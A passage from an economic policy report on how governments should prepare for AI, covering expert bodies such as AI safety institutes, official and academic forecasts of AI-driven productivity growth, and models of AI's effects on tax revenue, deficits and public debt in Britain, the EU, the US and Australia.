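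Lewis gives the example of the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal workers' retirement records on paper underground in Pennsylvania. AI could extract the data from scanned files in seconds, but if staff still had to fetch the paper, pensioners would wait almost as long as before.

The objection that a central expert body leaves ordinary departments unprepared is weak against a testing institute, which can examine a model without any change in the pensions department. It is strong when the task is to adopt AI or prepare the benefits system for mass unemployment, because ordinary departments have to do that work. De Minckwitz's AI ministers would make someone accountable in each department, but without expert staff they would depend on the centre for advice. The Tech Force goes further by placing teams of 30 to 40 people in most large agencies. Smaller countries may not have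 enough specialists to do the same. A government that could hire only 60 would have to choose between one strong testing team and about three people in each of 20 departments.

### Working closely with AI companies

Expert bodies need access to companies' models and often recruit from those companies, so they may come to see AI as the companies do. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament described AISI's research as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with leading AI developers. Mahmood wants CAISI to be a "front door" where companies can ask for help, including with deregulation, while it also tests their models for security risks. Members of the proposed reserve could advise the government while working for an AI company.

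None of this proves that either institute has been lenient with companies. But when access is voluntary, a company can respond to a critical report by sharing less next time. A legal right to test models would remove that threat, although companies might then volunteer less information about problems the tests missed.

A shared outlook could also mislead a finance ministry. People who have spent their careers building AI may overestimate how quickly other industries will adopt it, and so how much tax revenue it will bring. The ministry should therefore get its growth forecasts from economists as well as AI specialists.

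### Expertise without power

Even excellent advice may change little if nobody has to follow it. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, points out that AISI can't compel companies to work with it, or to act if it finds a serious risk. When asked in Parliament in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Regulators can oversee a bank that uses AI to approve loans this way, but not a criminal who uses AI to attack the bank. In August 2026 Narayan was still defending voluntary testing but had not ruled out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

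Parliament could make testing a condition of selling AI in Britain, but it couldn't force the US government to allow a model's export. AISI was one of the few organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but Coleman and Lawrence report that the American export controls of June 2026 ended that access. A University of Surrey press release on the episode advises governments to negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts.

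If an expert body lacks legal powers, governments have good reason to pass laws but not to delay hiring. They can recruit staff while parliament debates the powers. Even a regulator that could demand access to any model would achieve little without people who knew how to test it, and those people could also help write the law.

An expert body also needs some influence over spending. If an Office for Superintelligence found that the welfare department couldn't handle a doubling of benefit claims, the department would still have to bid for money at the next spending review. The Vaccine Taskforce avoided this problem by having its own budget. A cheaper solution would be to make the Treasury reply to each audit in the following budget, stating which weaknesses it would pay to fix and which risks it would accept.

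## How much growth AI will bring, and how soon

The four positions differ on three questions: how much growth AI will bring and when, whether that growth would help the public finances, and what limits governments' preparation. The urgency of the last two depends largely on the first. Governments can deal with AI through ordinary spending reviews if it adds a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, but if it adds several points within a few years, jobs and incomes could change a great deal before the budgets set in the next review expire.

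### What official forecasters assume

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (TFP) over the coming decade. In its October 2026 forecast, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) assumes that AI will add 0.2 points a year to British productivity growth by the medium term, out of total growth of 1.1 per cent in 2031.

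Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the OBR also thought AI could have a much larger effect, adding as much as 0.8 points within ten years. Most of that would come in the second half of the decade, largely after the current forecast ends.

Other estimates are similar. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), cites gains in British TFP of 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year. Another IMF paper estimates gains of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points a year for New Zealand. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, thinks AI will probably raise TFP by more than 2.3 per cent over a decade and labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent, according to the extract in barnoldlaw's *Productivity* (2025).

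The CBO's figure is for TFP, while the OBR's is for output per hour, its preferred measure. When TFP rises, investment becomes more profitable, so firms buy more equipment and output per hour rises further. In a standard growth model, the eventual gain in output per hour equals the gain in TFP divided by the labour share. With a labour share of 60 per cent, the CBO's 0.1 points would therefore raise output per hour by about 0.17 points.

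| Estimate | AI's effect on output per hour (points a year) | Total after ten years (%) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, United States | 0.17 | 1.7 | Forecast |
| OBR, UK | 0.2 | 2 | Forecast |
| OBR, UK, upper figure | Up to 0.8 by the tenth year | Up to about 4 | Possible outcome |
| Bellon and colleagues, UK | 0.17 to 0.83 | 1.7 to 8.7 | Range of estimates |
| IMF, New Zealand | 0.1 to 0.4 | 1 to 4 | Model estimate |
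| Productivity Commission, Australia | 0.42 | 4.3 | Estimate |

The totals are calculated as if each annual effect lasts for ten years, except that the effect in the OBR's upper figure rises evenly from zero. On this basis, the CBO and OBR figures nearly match. They are the only two in the table that feed directly into a national budget forecast, and both are near the bottom of the range.

Some forecasts outside government are far higher. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, cites a McKinsey forecast that generative AI could add 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points to annual GDP growth in advanced economies. In the studies Bellon and colleagues found, estimated ten-year gains in total factor productivity range from less than 1 per cent to 35 per cent (about 3 per cent a year).

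Economists seem to expect more growth from AI than the CBO does. Fortune (2026) reports that in one survey their median forecast for American labour productivity growth was 2.5 per cent a year between 2025 and 2030. That is one percentage point above the 1.5 per cent that Riedl used as a starting point for the federal budget. The survey figure covers productivity growth from every source, so AI accounts for only part of the gap, but the CBO's assumption would match these economists' views only if that part were small.

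### Australia's forecast

The Australian Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026* lists AI first among five changes that will shape the next 40 years. It also projects that GDP will grow by 2 per cent a year, down from 3 per cent over the past 40 years, mainly because the population will age and grow more slowly. It projects that income per person will rise by 55 per cent by 2065–66, or about 1.1 per cent a year.

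This rests on the assumption that productivity will grow by 1.2 per cent a year. The figure is a 30-year average, according to The Point's *The Intergenerational Report has found its shiny new toy*, and the first of these reports, in 2002, assumed 1.5 per cent. In The New Daily's *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026), Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, objects that 1.2 per cent is about what you would expect if AI didn't exist. He says people who really expect machines to match human experts talk of growth of 10 per cent a year or more.

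The first objection is only partly right. Switzer's *Can AI fix Australia’s productivity flatline?* describes a Treasury paper on AI with two alternatives to the main assumption. In the worse one, AI spreads slowly, other problems hold the economy back, and productivity grows by 0.5 to 0.8 per cent a year, about its current underlying rate. Australia therefore needs an extra 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points to reach 1.2 per cent. The Productivity Commission estimates that AI would add 0.42 points, more than half of that. So AI matters in the Treasury's forecast, but mostly because it would help return productivity growth to normal.

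Browne's second point is stronger. In the Treasury's better alternative, productivity grows by 1.5 to 2 per cent a year. Over 40 years, output per hour would rise by 61 per cent in the main case, by 81 to 121 per cent in the better one and by 22 to 38 per cent in the worse one. These differences are large, but rich countries have often had productivity growth of 2 per cent without any transformative technology. The Treasury's range leaves out faster growth, the outcome that would matter most for its 40-year projections, whereas the British government's AI scenarios include a future with growth as fast as in the post-war boom.

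### The arithmetic behind the low estimates

Many low estimates come from treating the economy as a list of tasks. Forecasters estimate what share of tasks AI could affect, what share of those tasks firms will find it profitable to use AI for, and how much AI will save on each one. They multiply the three to get the gain in total factor productivity (TFP).

The best-known example is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For the United States over ten years, Acemoglu assumes that:

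- AI can affect about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their economic value.
- Firms will find AI profitable for 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
- AI cuts the labour cost of such a task by 27 per cent. Since labour is a little over half of the total cost, the overall saving is 14.4 per cent.

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

The result is a gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowers the ten-year figure to about 0.53 per cent to allow for tasks that will be harder for AI to learn than the ones researchers have tested.

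Because the method multiplies its inputs, moderate disagreements about each of them produce enormous disagreements about growth. The alternatives below are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Input changed | Gain in TFP over ten years (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| AI can affect 60% of tasks | 2.0 |
| Firms find AI profitable for 80% of the tasks it can affect | 2.3 |
| AI saves 40% of the total cost of a task | 1.8 |
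| All three | 19 |

Each change alone roughly triples the gain, and all three together multiply it by 29. Published estimates vary nearly as widely. Bellon and colleagues report estimates of 23 to 80 per cent for the share of tasks AI could support, and 15 to 55 per cent for the productivity gain on those tasks. Multiplying the two low figures gives an overall gain of about 3.5 per cent, and multiplying the two high ones gives 44 per cent, before allowing for firms that adopt AI slowly or not at all.

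Someone who expects faster change could first question Acemoglu's 23 per cent, which comes from a study of when it would pay to build a computer vision system to inspect images in place of a worker. A general-purpose model that a firm can rent by the minute has very different costs. The 27 per cent is also dated. It averages two experiments with early language models, one on customer service and one on writing, in which people still did most of the work. The saving could be much larger if AI completes a whole task and someone only checks the result.

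The method also misses new products and any speeding-up of research, because it counts only savings on existing work. Bellon and colleagues warn that current estimates could prove too low because they leave out faster research. Export Finance Australia's *World—Artificial intelligence provides upside for growth and productivity* offers some evidence that new products matter too. It attributes stronger American productivity in 2026 to faster and more accurate work, a shift towards more valuable tasks and revenue from new products, rather than simple cost-cutting. In the business survey it cites, 44 per cent of firms used AI to help with employees' existing tasks, 11 per cent used it for new tasks and 10 per cent used it to do tasks that people had previously done.

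Acemoglu's calculation is still useful because anyone with a higher forecast has to say which of its numbers they would change. But its inputs describe the AI of several years ago, so a forecast for the 2030s should not rest on them.

### Bottlenecks and 150 years of steady growth

Charles Jones, whose separate work on extinction risk supports very large safety budgets, is cautious about how soon growth will accelerate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet all arrived during that time, yet growth stayed close to that rate. Perhaps each new technology kept growth going as the gains from earlier ones ran out, and perhaps AI will do the same.

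Jones also argues that bottlenecks will slow the gains. Most products depend on many tasks, so the tasks that machines can't do limit the gains from automating the rest. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work, 30 of them spent writing software. If AI writes the software instantly and at no cost, the project still takes 70 hours. The same staff can complete about 43 per cent more projects, which is a large gain but far from unlimited output.

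Britain's cotton boom shows the same limit. In *Australia can be big winner from AI revolution* (The Australian Financial Review, 2026), the Australian treasurer, Jim Chalmers, recalls that Britain's cotton output rose tenfold in the 40 years to 1800. That is about 6 per cent a year. The British economy as a whole grew far more slowly, because most people worked in industries that had changed much less.

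Bottlenecks delay growth, but the limit they set rises as AI does more of the work. In the same example, if AI did 60 of the 100 hours, the staff could complete 2.5 times as many projects. If it did 90 hours, they could complete ten times as many, and if it did 99, a hundred times as many, so most of the gain comes near the end. An economy could therefore automate much of its work with modest results and then speed up sharply, which makes weak productivity figures today poor evidence about the late 2030s.

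How much growth AI brings depends on which tasks remain unautomated. AI can already do much of the work in software and analysis, while construction, nursing and planning permission still need people, robots or changes in the law. Because of the Baumol effect, the unautomated part of the economy can also take up a growing share of spending.

The long record of steady growth is a weaker argument. It covers one country after industrialisation, and growth was much slower before that, so the rate can change. Chalmers gives some reasons why AI might differ from earlier technologies: it may be able to develop itself, it costs much less to use than to build, and it could raise productivity in services, where past advances often did little. The first reason is the most important because AI that did most AI research could remove some bottlenecks itself, whereas electricity could not improve itself.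 AI would still have to wait for factories, experiments and permits.

### Why capability and productivity diverge

The strongest evidence for faster change comes from measurements of AI. In November 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The paper measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, by how many hours they take a skilled person. It found that the length of task AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

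Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. If that pace continued until late 2027, models would complete tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. No official productivity forecast includes anything growing at a similar rate.

National output has not followed, partly because AI that succeeds half the time saves a business less than half the work. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours, and checking AI's attempt takes two. If half the attempts fail and the employee then does the task from scratch, the average is seven hours (2 + 0.5 × 10), a saving of 30 per cent. If nine attempts in ten succeed, the average falls to three hours and the saving rises to 70 per cent. For many firms, greater reliability on short tasks would be worth more than occasional success on very long ones.

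Software is also a small part of the economy, and METR's tasks have clearer goals than most office work. A model that can write a new payroll system in a day lacks information about which of a company's unwritten rules the system has to follow.

Firms adopt AI much more slowly than it improves. In September 2026, 30 per cent of British businesses reported using at least one type of AI, up from 15 per cent two years earlier, according to the survey the OBR cites. Adoption doubled once, while METR's measure would double more than six times in two years at its current pace. Many firms that adopt AI use it only lightly. In Australia about two-thirds of businesses use it in some form, but Information Age reports that fewer than one in ten describe their use as significant. The Australian Treasury warns that firms also have to invest in new processes, management practices and skills to become more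 productive with AI.

During that investment, AI can even lower measured productivity, because staff spend paid hours redesigning their work without producing anything extra to sell. The gains come later, which could explain why most of the gain in the OBR's upper figure comes in the second half of the decade.

Governments can shorten the delay somewhat. In a model of the British economy, Bellon and colleagues find that halving regulatory constraints and training more people in AI skills would together raise the output gains from AI by two-thirds. They also compare countries and find that skills influence adoption most, ahead of infrastructure and openness to trade. If AI would otherwise add 0.2 points a year, as the OBR assumes, an increase of two-thirds would raise that to about 0.33, which is worthwhile but small compared with the uncertainty about AI itself.

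The gap between capability and output therefore doesn't show that METR's results are wrong or that growth is about to take off. Slow adoption makes the CBO's and OBR's figures reasonable for the next two or three years. They look too low for the early 2030s, because they would be right only if firms got very little out of systems that can already do several days' skilled work.

### What would show that the forecasts are too low

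GDP, the most obvious measure to watch, is easy to misread because building data centres adds to it whether or not anyone uses them well. Chalmers cites both an IMF estimate that investment in AI could raise global growth by 0.3 percentage points this year and a pipeline of data centres in Australia worth about 5 per cent of annual GDP. An investment boom like this can end without any lasting rise in productivity.

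Output per hour is a better test, but statisticians struggle to measure it. In September 2026 Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a new method of counting working hours, which uses a wider range of data and counts more of people's annual leave. It raised estimated growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4 to 1 per cent a year. The 0.6-point revision is three times what the OBR expects AI to add, and equals the gap between the OBR's central assumption and its upper figure. Britain could therefore have been in either case without the official data showing which.

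The revision hardly changed output per worker, so that measure is a safer guide for now. The OBR has begun comparing output per worker across industries to see whether productivity is rising fastest where firms make or use AI.

| Industry | Growth in output per worker, 2016–2019 (% a year) | 2022 to autumn 2024 | Late 2024 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT, media and telecoms | 5.6 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
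| Law, accounting, science and other professional services | 1.1 | −0.8 | 3.7 |
| Banking, insurance and other finance | 2.5 | −3.9 | 0.3 |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.1 | −3.3 | 3.2 |
| Shops and wholesalers | 1.2 | −2.0 | 2.4 |

The first two rows fit what an AI boom should look like, but the others do not. Hotels and restaurants have sped up about as much as professional firms, although AI probably affects them less. Finance, one of the heaviest users of AI in Australia, has grown more slowly than before the pandemic. Figures for such short periods also vary a lot. The evidence would be much more convincing if the first two industries kept their lead for another two or three years, finance joined them, and hotels and restaurants fell back.

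Without AI, the OBR's forecast for productivity growth across the whole British economy in 2031 would be about 0.9 per cent. If AI added 0.8 points instead of the 0.2 in the OBR's central assumption, growth would be about 1.7 per cent. Several years of growth at roughly that rate, without an investment boom or a change in how hours are counted to explain it, would show that the central assumption was too low. In the United States, several years of growth at the 2.5 per cent that economists expect would cast the same doubt on the CBO's assumption.

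By then a government would have lost most of the time it had to prepare. The inputs to Acemoglu's calculation should change sooner, and officials could track them directly. Acemoglu assumes that firms will profitably use AI for 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks after ten years. If careful surveys found that firms had already passed that level in 2027, his estimate would be too low, whatever the productivity statistics showed. Existing surveys can't show this because they mostly record whether a firm uses AI at all, so a company that drafts a few emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts department. Officials could cheaply ask firms how many hours of work AI does, how often staff have to redo that work and what the AI costs. The answers would give a treasury earlier warning than GDP.

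## Whether AI-driven growth would ease or strain public finances

Public finances would not necessarily improve if AI raised growth well above official forecasts. A bigger economy produces more tax revenue, but richer people also expect better hospitals and schools. And if AI moves income from wages to profits, most governments collect less tax on each pound of that income.

### How growth can widen a deficit

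Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, start from an equation that is true by definition:

b = E − a × L − k × (1 − L) − c × (1 − E) − r

Every amount is a share of value added, which is close to GDP. The primary deficit, b, is spending minus revenue, excluding interest on debt. E is spending on public services such as health care and education. L is the labour share and a is the tax rate on labour, so a × L is the tax revenue from wages. The rest of national income goes to owners of capital, who pay tax at the rate k. People pay consumption tax, c, on what they buy privately but not on public services. The last term, r, is all other taxes minus cash benefits and other spending.

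Suppose a government taxes labour at 40 per cent and capital at 20 per cent, and workers receive 60 per cent of national income. The two taxes raise 32 per cent of national income, 24 from labour and 8 from capital. If AI cuts the labour share to 55 per cent, they raise 22 from labour and 9 from capital, or 31 in total. The deficit then grows by one percentage point of national income, unless spending also falls as a share of national income.

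The government may still have more money than before. If the economy also grows by 10 per cent, from 100 to 110, the two taxes bring in 31 per cent of 110, or 34.1, which is 6.6 per cent more than the original 32. Ministers could then increase spending by 6.6 per cent without borrowing more, but not by the full 10 per cent.

### A model of the European Union

Bastani and colleagues apply this arithmetic in a model of the 27 EU countries, using data from 2023. In both the market sector and public services, AI lets capital, meaning machines and software, take over tasks from workers. Capital already does about 54 per cent of the tasks in the market sector and 22 per cent in public services. The average tax rate is 37 per cent on labour and 19.6 per cent on capital, so moving one point of national income from workers to owners of capital reduces tax revenue by about 0.17 points.

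In the main scenario, capital takes over another 5 per cent of all tasks in the market sector and another 2.5 per cent in public services. Each newly automated task initially costs 20 per cent less. At the historical pace, with the labour share falling by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, a change of this size would take 25 to 50 years. The model includes no timeline for AI to bring it about.

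The result depends on how the government sets the level of public services. It can provide the services people would choose if they paid the full cost themselves, in which case services grow with the economy, or it can freeze the number of school places, hospital treatments and hours of care.

| | Services follow demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output (%) | 12.3 | 14.0 |
| Growth in public services (%) | 11.3 | 0 |
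| Effect on the deficit of income moving to capital (points) | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| Effect of public services' share of the economy (points) | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| Total change in the deficit (points of value added) | +0.87 | −1.54 |

If public services are frozen, private consumption rises by 17 per cent while schools and hospitals provide only what they did before. Voters seem unlikely to accept that for long. Between the two extremes, public services could grow by 7.3 per cent without increasing the deficit, so AI would pay for about two-thirds of the improvement people would want.

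The larger deficit is manageable. By the model's figures, raising the tax rate on capital from 19.6 to about 21.3 per cent would close the gap if investors didn't respond. The increase also varies a lot between countries. The deficit rises by 1.43 points in Slovakia, where the tax rate on labour is 29 points higher than the rate on capital, and by 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the difference is only 7 points.

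The model assumes that firms can rent as much capital as they want at a constant price, which may be unrealistic if every country is building data centres at once. If the amount of capital can't grow, wages fall by 9 to 10 per cent instead of rising by 2.8 per cent. The deficit still rises when services follow demand, by 0.47 points, and still falls when they are fixed, by 0.34 points, but both changes are smaller.

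The model also assumes that cash benefits, which are 17.6 per cent of value added, grow as fast as the economy. If they rose only in line with wages, their share would fall by about 1.5 points, and if they rose with prices it would fall by 2 points. Either change would more than cancel out the larger deficit, but the incomes of pensioners and other people on benefits would fall well behind the national average. Britain's state pension is linked to wages, which makes it expensive in a wage boom but would make it cheaper relative to GDP if most of the gains from AI went to capital.

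Finally, everyone in the model has a job. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their results probably understate the pressure on budgets for this reason.

### Why dearer public services add so little

In the main scenario, the Baumol effect, which makes services such as nursing and teaching relatively more expensive, accounts for only about a tenth of the increase in the deficit.

This is partly because wages rise by just 2.8 per cent, which makes public services 1.5 per cent more expensive relative to other goods. People would then want slightly less of them. Estimates from 17 European countries suggest that the quantity of public services would fall by about 1 per cent relative to private consumption, so spending on them would rise by about 0.5 per cent relative to private spending. Public services make up 18 per cent of the economy, so their share would rise by less than 0.1 percentage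 points.

The Baumol effect plays a much larger role in the OBR's long-term projections than in the EU model. It accounts for most of the cost pressures that add about 50 per cent to British health spending over 45 years. The two results are compatible because the Baumol effect is strong when wages rise quickly, and wages rise slowly in the EU model, where most of the gains go to capital. When Bastani and colleagues assume instead that AI makes private-sector workers more productive without replacing them, wages rise, public services become more expensive, and the labour share within each sector stays the same. A government is therefore unlikely to face the full force of both a falling labour share and rising public service costs at once.

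The EU model assumes that demand for public services grows in proportion to income. If demand for health care grew faster than income, as it has in the United States, spending would rise by more than the model predicts.

In this model, the deficit still rises if public services automate as quickly as the market sector and expand with demand. It rises by 0.92 points, slightly more than in the main scenario. The services become cheaper to provide, but the economy also grows more, people want more services, and all the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital. If the level of services is fixed, faster automation does help, and the deficit falls by 1.78 points. The savings that the Tony Blair Institute expects from AI in government would likewise reduce borrowing only if ministers didn't spend them on better services.

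### When the owners live abroad

The main scenario assumes that Europeans own all the capital in Europe. That is doubtful for AI, since the leading companies are American and Chinese.

Bastani and colleagues therefore test a case in which foreign investors finance all the additional capital and pay tax only in their own countries. Even if the government freezes public services, the deficit rises by 2.9 percentage points of value added, because the profits go abroad, where European capital and consumption taxes don't apply. Europeans' incomes grow only through wages, so their demand for public services barely rises, and the two spending rules produce almost the same result.

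In the model, governments avoid most of the damage if they tax profits where the capital operates. The deficit then rises by 0.8 points if services follow demand and by 0.2 points if they are fixed. The model leaves out foreign investors' response to the lower return, which might include investing elsewhere. Such a tax would also be much easier to apply to a data centre in Finland than to one in Virginia that serves Finnish customers.

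This case matters for Britain because it resembles the government's Transformation Economy scenario, in which most of the profits from AI go overseas. A country in that position could have fast GDP growth and still struggle to pay for its existing services.

### Four scenarios for American debt

Dynan and colleagues study the effect of AI on US federal debt over 30 years. The CBO projects that, without policy changes, debt will rise from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent. That projection already includes a small boost from AI, and Dynan and colleagues' scenarios add to it.

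| Scenario | Extra TFP growth (points a year) | Who receives the extra income | Fall in number of workers (%) | Reduction in debt (points of GDP) | Debt after 30 years (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 | Everyone, in proportion to current income | 0 | 39 | 136 |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 | Richest fifth, from work and capital | 0 | 49 | 126 |
| 3. Workers lose jobs and struggle to find new ones | 0.5 | Richest fifth, from work and capital | 2 | 49 | 126 |
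| 4. Capital gains and jobs disappear permanently | 1.0 | Richest fifth, from capital only | 6 | 49 | 126 |

In the first scenario, GDP is 16 per cent higher after 30 years and debt is 39 percentage points of GDP lower. Higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of those points. Another 7 come from existing debt shrinking relative to the economy, after allowing for higher interest rates. The other 30 come from spending growing more slowly than GDP.

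Spending lags partly because American law raises Social Security pensions with prices, not wages, once people retire. It also lags because of how forecasters treat the budgets that Congress sets each year for defence, transport, research and other programmes. Dynan and colleagues follow the CBO's usual practice of letting these budgets rise only with inflation for the first ten years. The budgets are projected to fall from 6.1 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 per cent in 2056.

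In practice, Congress has kept most of this spending fairly stable relative to GDP for decades. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". Without the 30 points that come from spending growing more slowly than GDP, debt would be only about 9 points lower and would still reach roughly 166 per cent of GDP.

Greater inequality helps the federal budget in the second scenario because the richest fifth of households pay 25.9 per cent of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6 per cent for all households. The result assumes that Congress doesn't use the extra revenue to help everyone else.

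The third scenario has the same debt as the second because Dynan and colleagues assume that people who keep their jobs work longer or become more skilled, making up for the lost output, and because they leave out the extra benefits that unemployed people would claim. The matching figures therefore don't mean that losing 3 million workers would cost the government nothing.

The fourth scenario has twice as much extra growth, and GDP is 35 per cent higher after 30 years. But debt falls no further, because all the extra income goes to capital, which is taxed at only 15 per cent. If workers in the richest fifth shared the gains, debt would fall by 94 points instead of 49, to 81 per cent of GDP, which is below its present level.

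Interest rates matter less than who receives the income. If faster growth didn't raise rates at all, debt in the first scenario would be another 12 points lower.

Estimates over shorter periods are much smaller. Kent Smetters of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to improve the federal budget balance by about $400 billion over ten years, according to the Concord Coalition. That averages about $40 billion a year, less than 2 per cent of the deficit the CBO expects in 2030. The estimate is preliminary and assumes modest growth. Smetters expects the kind of AI now common to raise GDP by about 1.5 per cent by 2035 and by less than 4 per cent by 2075.

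The Yale Budget Lab estimates that federal revenue would be $216 billion higher in 2030 if GDP grew much faster, at 3.3 per cent a year, and the labour share fell, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). The CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year, about ten times the extra revenue.

The lab has also modelled productivity growth of 2.5 per cent a year, up from 1.8 per cent over the past decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a favourable version in which displaced workers move gradually into new jobs and the deficit shrinks. But Martha Gimbel, who runs the lab, told Fortune that AI was unlikely to be a "free, infinite money tree". Fortune reports that neither of the lab's scenarios would keep debt at its current level unless the government also held spending steady.

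### What Britain would lose if wages shrank

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has estimated how much tax revenue Britain would lose if AI moved income from wages to profits without changing total GDP. Wages and salaries stay at 40 per cent of GDP in the OBR's usual long-term projection, but fall to 20 per cent by 2075–76 in this scenario. The government collects an average of 46 per cent of wages in tax but only 27 per cent of profits, so this shift would reduce revenue by nearly 4 per cent of GDP. Total tax would fall from about 38 per cent of GDP to less than 35 per cent.

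Halving the wage share is among the most extreme assumptions economists have modelled. The broader labour share, which includes employers' contributions and self-employed people's income, has stayed at around 55 per cent of British GDP since the mid-1980s, even as computers and the internet spread through the economy.

The OBR says AI could raise or lower labour's share of income. If AI replaces workers, more income goes to its owners. If it makes workers more productive, both wages and profits rise, and the effect on their shares is unclear. New kinds of work could raise labour's share. In November 2025, the OBR estimated that over the next ten years AI could replace the work of about 10 per cent of the labour force and assist another 30 per cent. That suggests labour's share won't collapse soon, although AI can now complete much longer tasks than it could when the estimate was made.

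At the OBR's tax rates, each percentage point of GDP that moved from wages to profits would reduce tax revenue by about £6 billion a year in today's economy. If nothing else changed, a shift of two and a half points would use up the chancellor's October headroom against the fiscal rules.

Growth could make up for the lost revenue over a longer period. With tax at 34.7 per cent of GDP instead of 38.5 per cent, for example, the economy would have to be about 11 per cent larger to produce the same revenue. An extra 0.25 percentage points of growth a year would achieve that in 45 years. This would protect the government's income in pounds, but not its ability to raise pensions and public-sector pay as the country became richer.

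### What longer lives would cost

AI could also affect public finances by keeping people alive longer. *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025) estimates how AI in medicine might change US spending on Social Security, on Medicare (public health insurance for older people) and on the resulting debt interest. By 2044, the annual deficit could be as much as 1.63 per cent of GDP higher or 0.82 per cent of GDP lower.

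The difference depends on what kind of progress AI brings. Earlier diagnosis could prevent expensive emergencies, and automated paperwork could make each treatment cheaper. But if people live longer and the annual cost of their care stays the same, the government pays for more years of pensions and treatment. People might also use more care if it becomes cheaper. The worst result is twice as large as the best, so a finance ministry shouldn't assume that better medicine will save money.

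Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, find that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could reduce the annual deficit by about 5 per cent of GDP by 2036. However, five side effects could offset more than half of that gain: longer lives, lower taxes on capital than on wages, fewer people in work, higher interest rates and an arms race in military AI.

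Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, reports that a highly disruptive scenario would add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036 and leave 6 million fewer people in work. Debt interest would be about $60 billion higher in 2036, and defence spending would be over $350 billion higher across the decade.

Longer lives probably account for a fairly small part of the lost gain within ten years. Social Security pensions average more than $22,500 a year, so paying them to another 3 million people would cost at least $68 billion a year, plus health care. Together, the five side effects reduce the gain by more than $1.1 trillion a year. Most of that presumably comes from taxing capital more lightly and from fewer people working.

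The cost of longer lives would keep growing after 2036, as more people survived into their eighties and nineties. In a scenario unrelated to AI, Britain's OBR modelled a population with lower death rates and more births, and found that debt would be about 40 per cent of GDP higher by 2075–76 than in its main projection.

Governments could offset some of this by raising the pension age, but mass unemployment would put pressure on them to lower it. In their fourth scenario, Dynan and colleagues suggest that the United States might lower the retirement age so that older workers free up jobs for younger ones. A country that did this while people were living longer would pay for many more years of retirement.

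### Why the estimates disagree

The studies disagree partly because they model different scenarios. Smetters assumes a small increase in growth over ten years, while Dynan and colleagues assume a large one over 30. The OBR holds GDP constant to isolate the effect of lower wages. National tax systems also differ. In Dynan and colleagues' model, higher incomes for the rich bring in extra revenue because American income tax is progressive, whereas the EU model uses a single tax rate for all wages.

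The assumption about spending matters more than any of these differences. In the EU model, it changes the result by 2.4 points of value added and determines whether AI increases or reduces the deficit. Similarly, in the OBR's scenario of faster productivity growth, British debt falls far more if governments let much of their spending grow more slowly than the economy.

Whether AI reduces American debt in Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario could also depend on spending. In the first scenario, spending grows more slowly than GDP, which lowers debt by 30 points of GDP. Doubling the extra growth would roughly double that effect to 60 points, more than the whole 49-point reduction in debt in the fourth scenario. If spending kept up with GDP, debt would probably be no lower than without the extra growth from AI.

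The main political choice is therefore whether to let public spending fall as a share of national income. Services could still improve every year while the private economy grew faster, so this need not mean cuts. But public-sector pay, pensions or the range of services would have to fall behind what the private economy offered. A government unwilling to accept this could tax capital more heavily, although that would be difficult if the capital could move abroad.

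History suggests that governments usually let spending rise with GDP. According to the OBR, British public spending has stayed between about 35 and 45 per cent of GDP since the Second World War, except during major shocks. Median personal income in the United States is more than 50 per cent higher than it was half a century ago, yet Dynan and colleagues note that few Americans support higher taxes or lower benefits. The technology boom of the 1990s helped reduce the federal deficit by about 60 per cent between 1992 and 2002, but Bove reports that the gains eroded within a decade.

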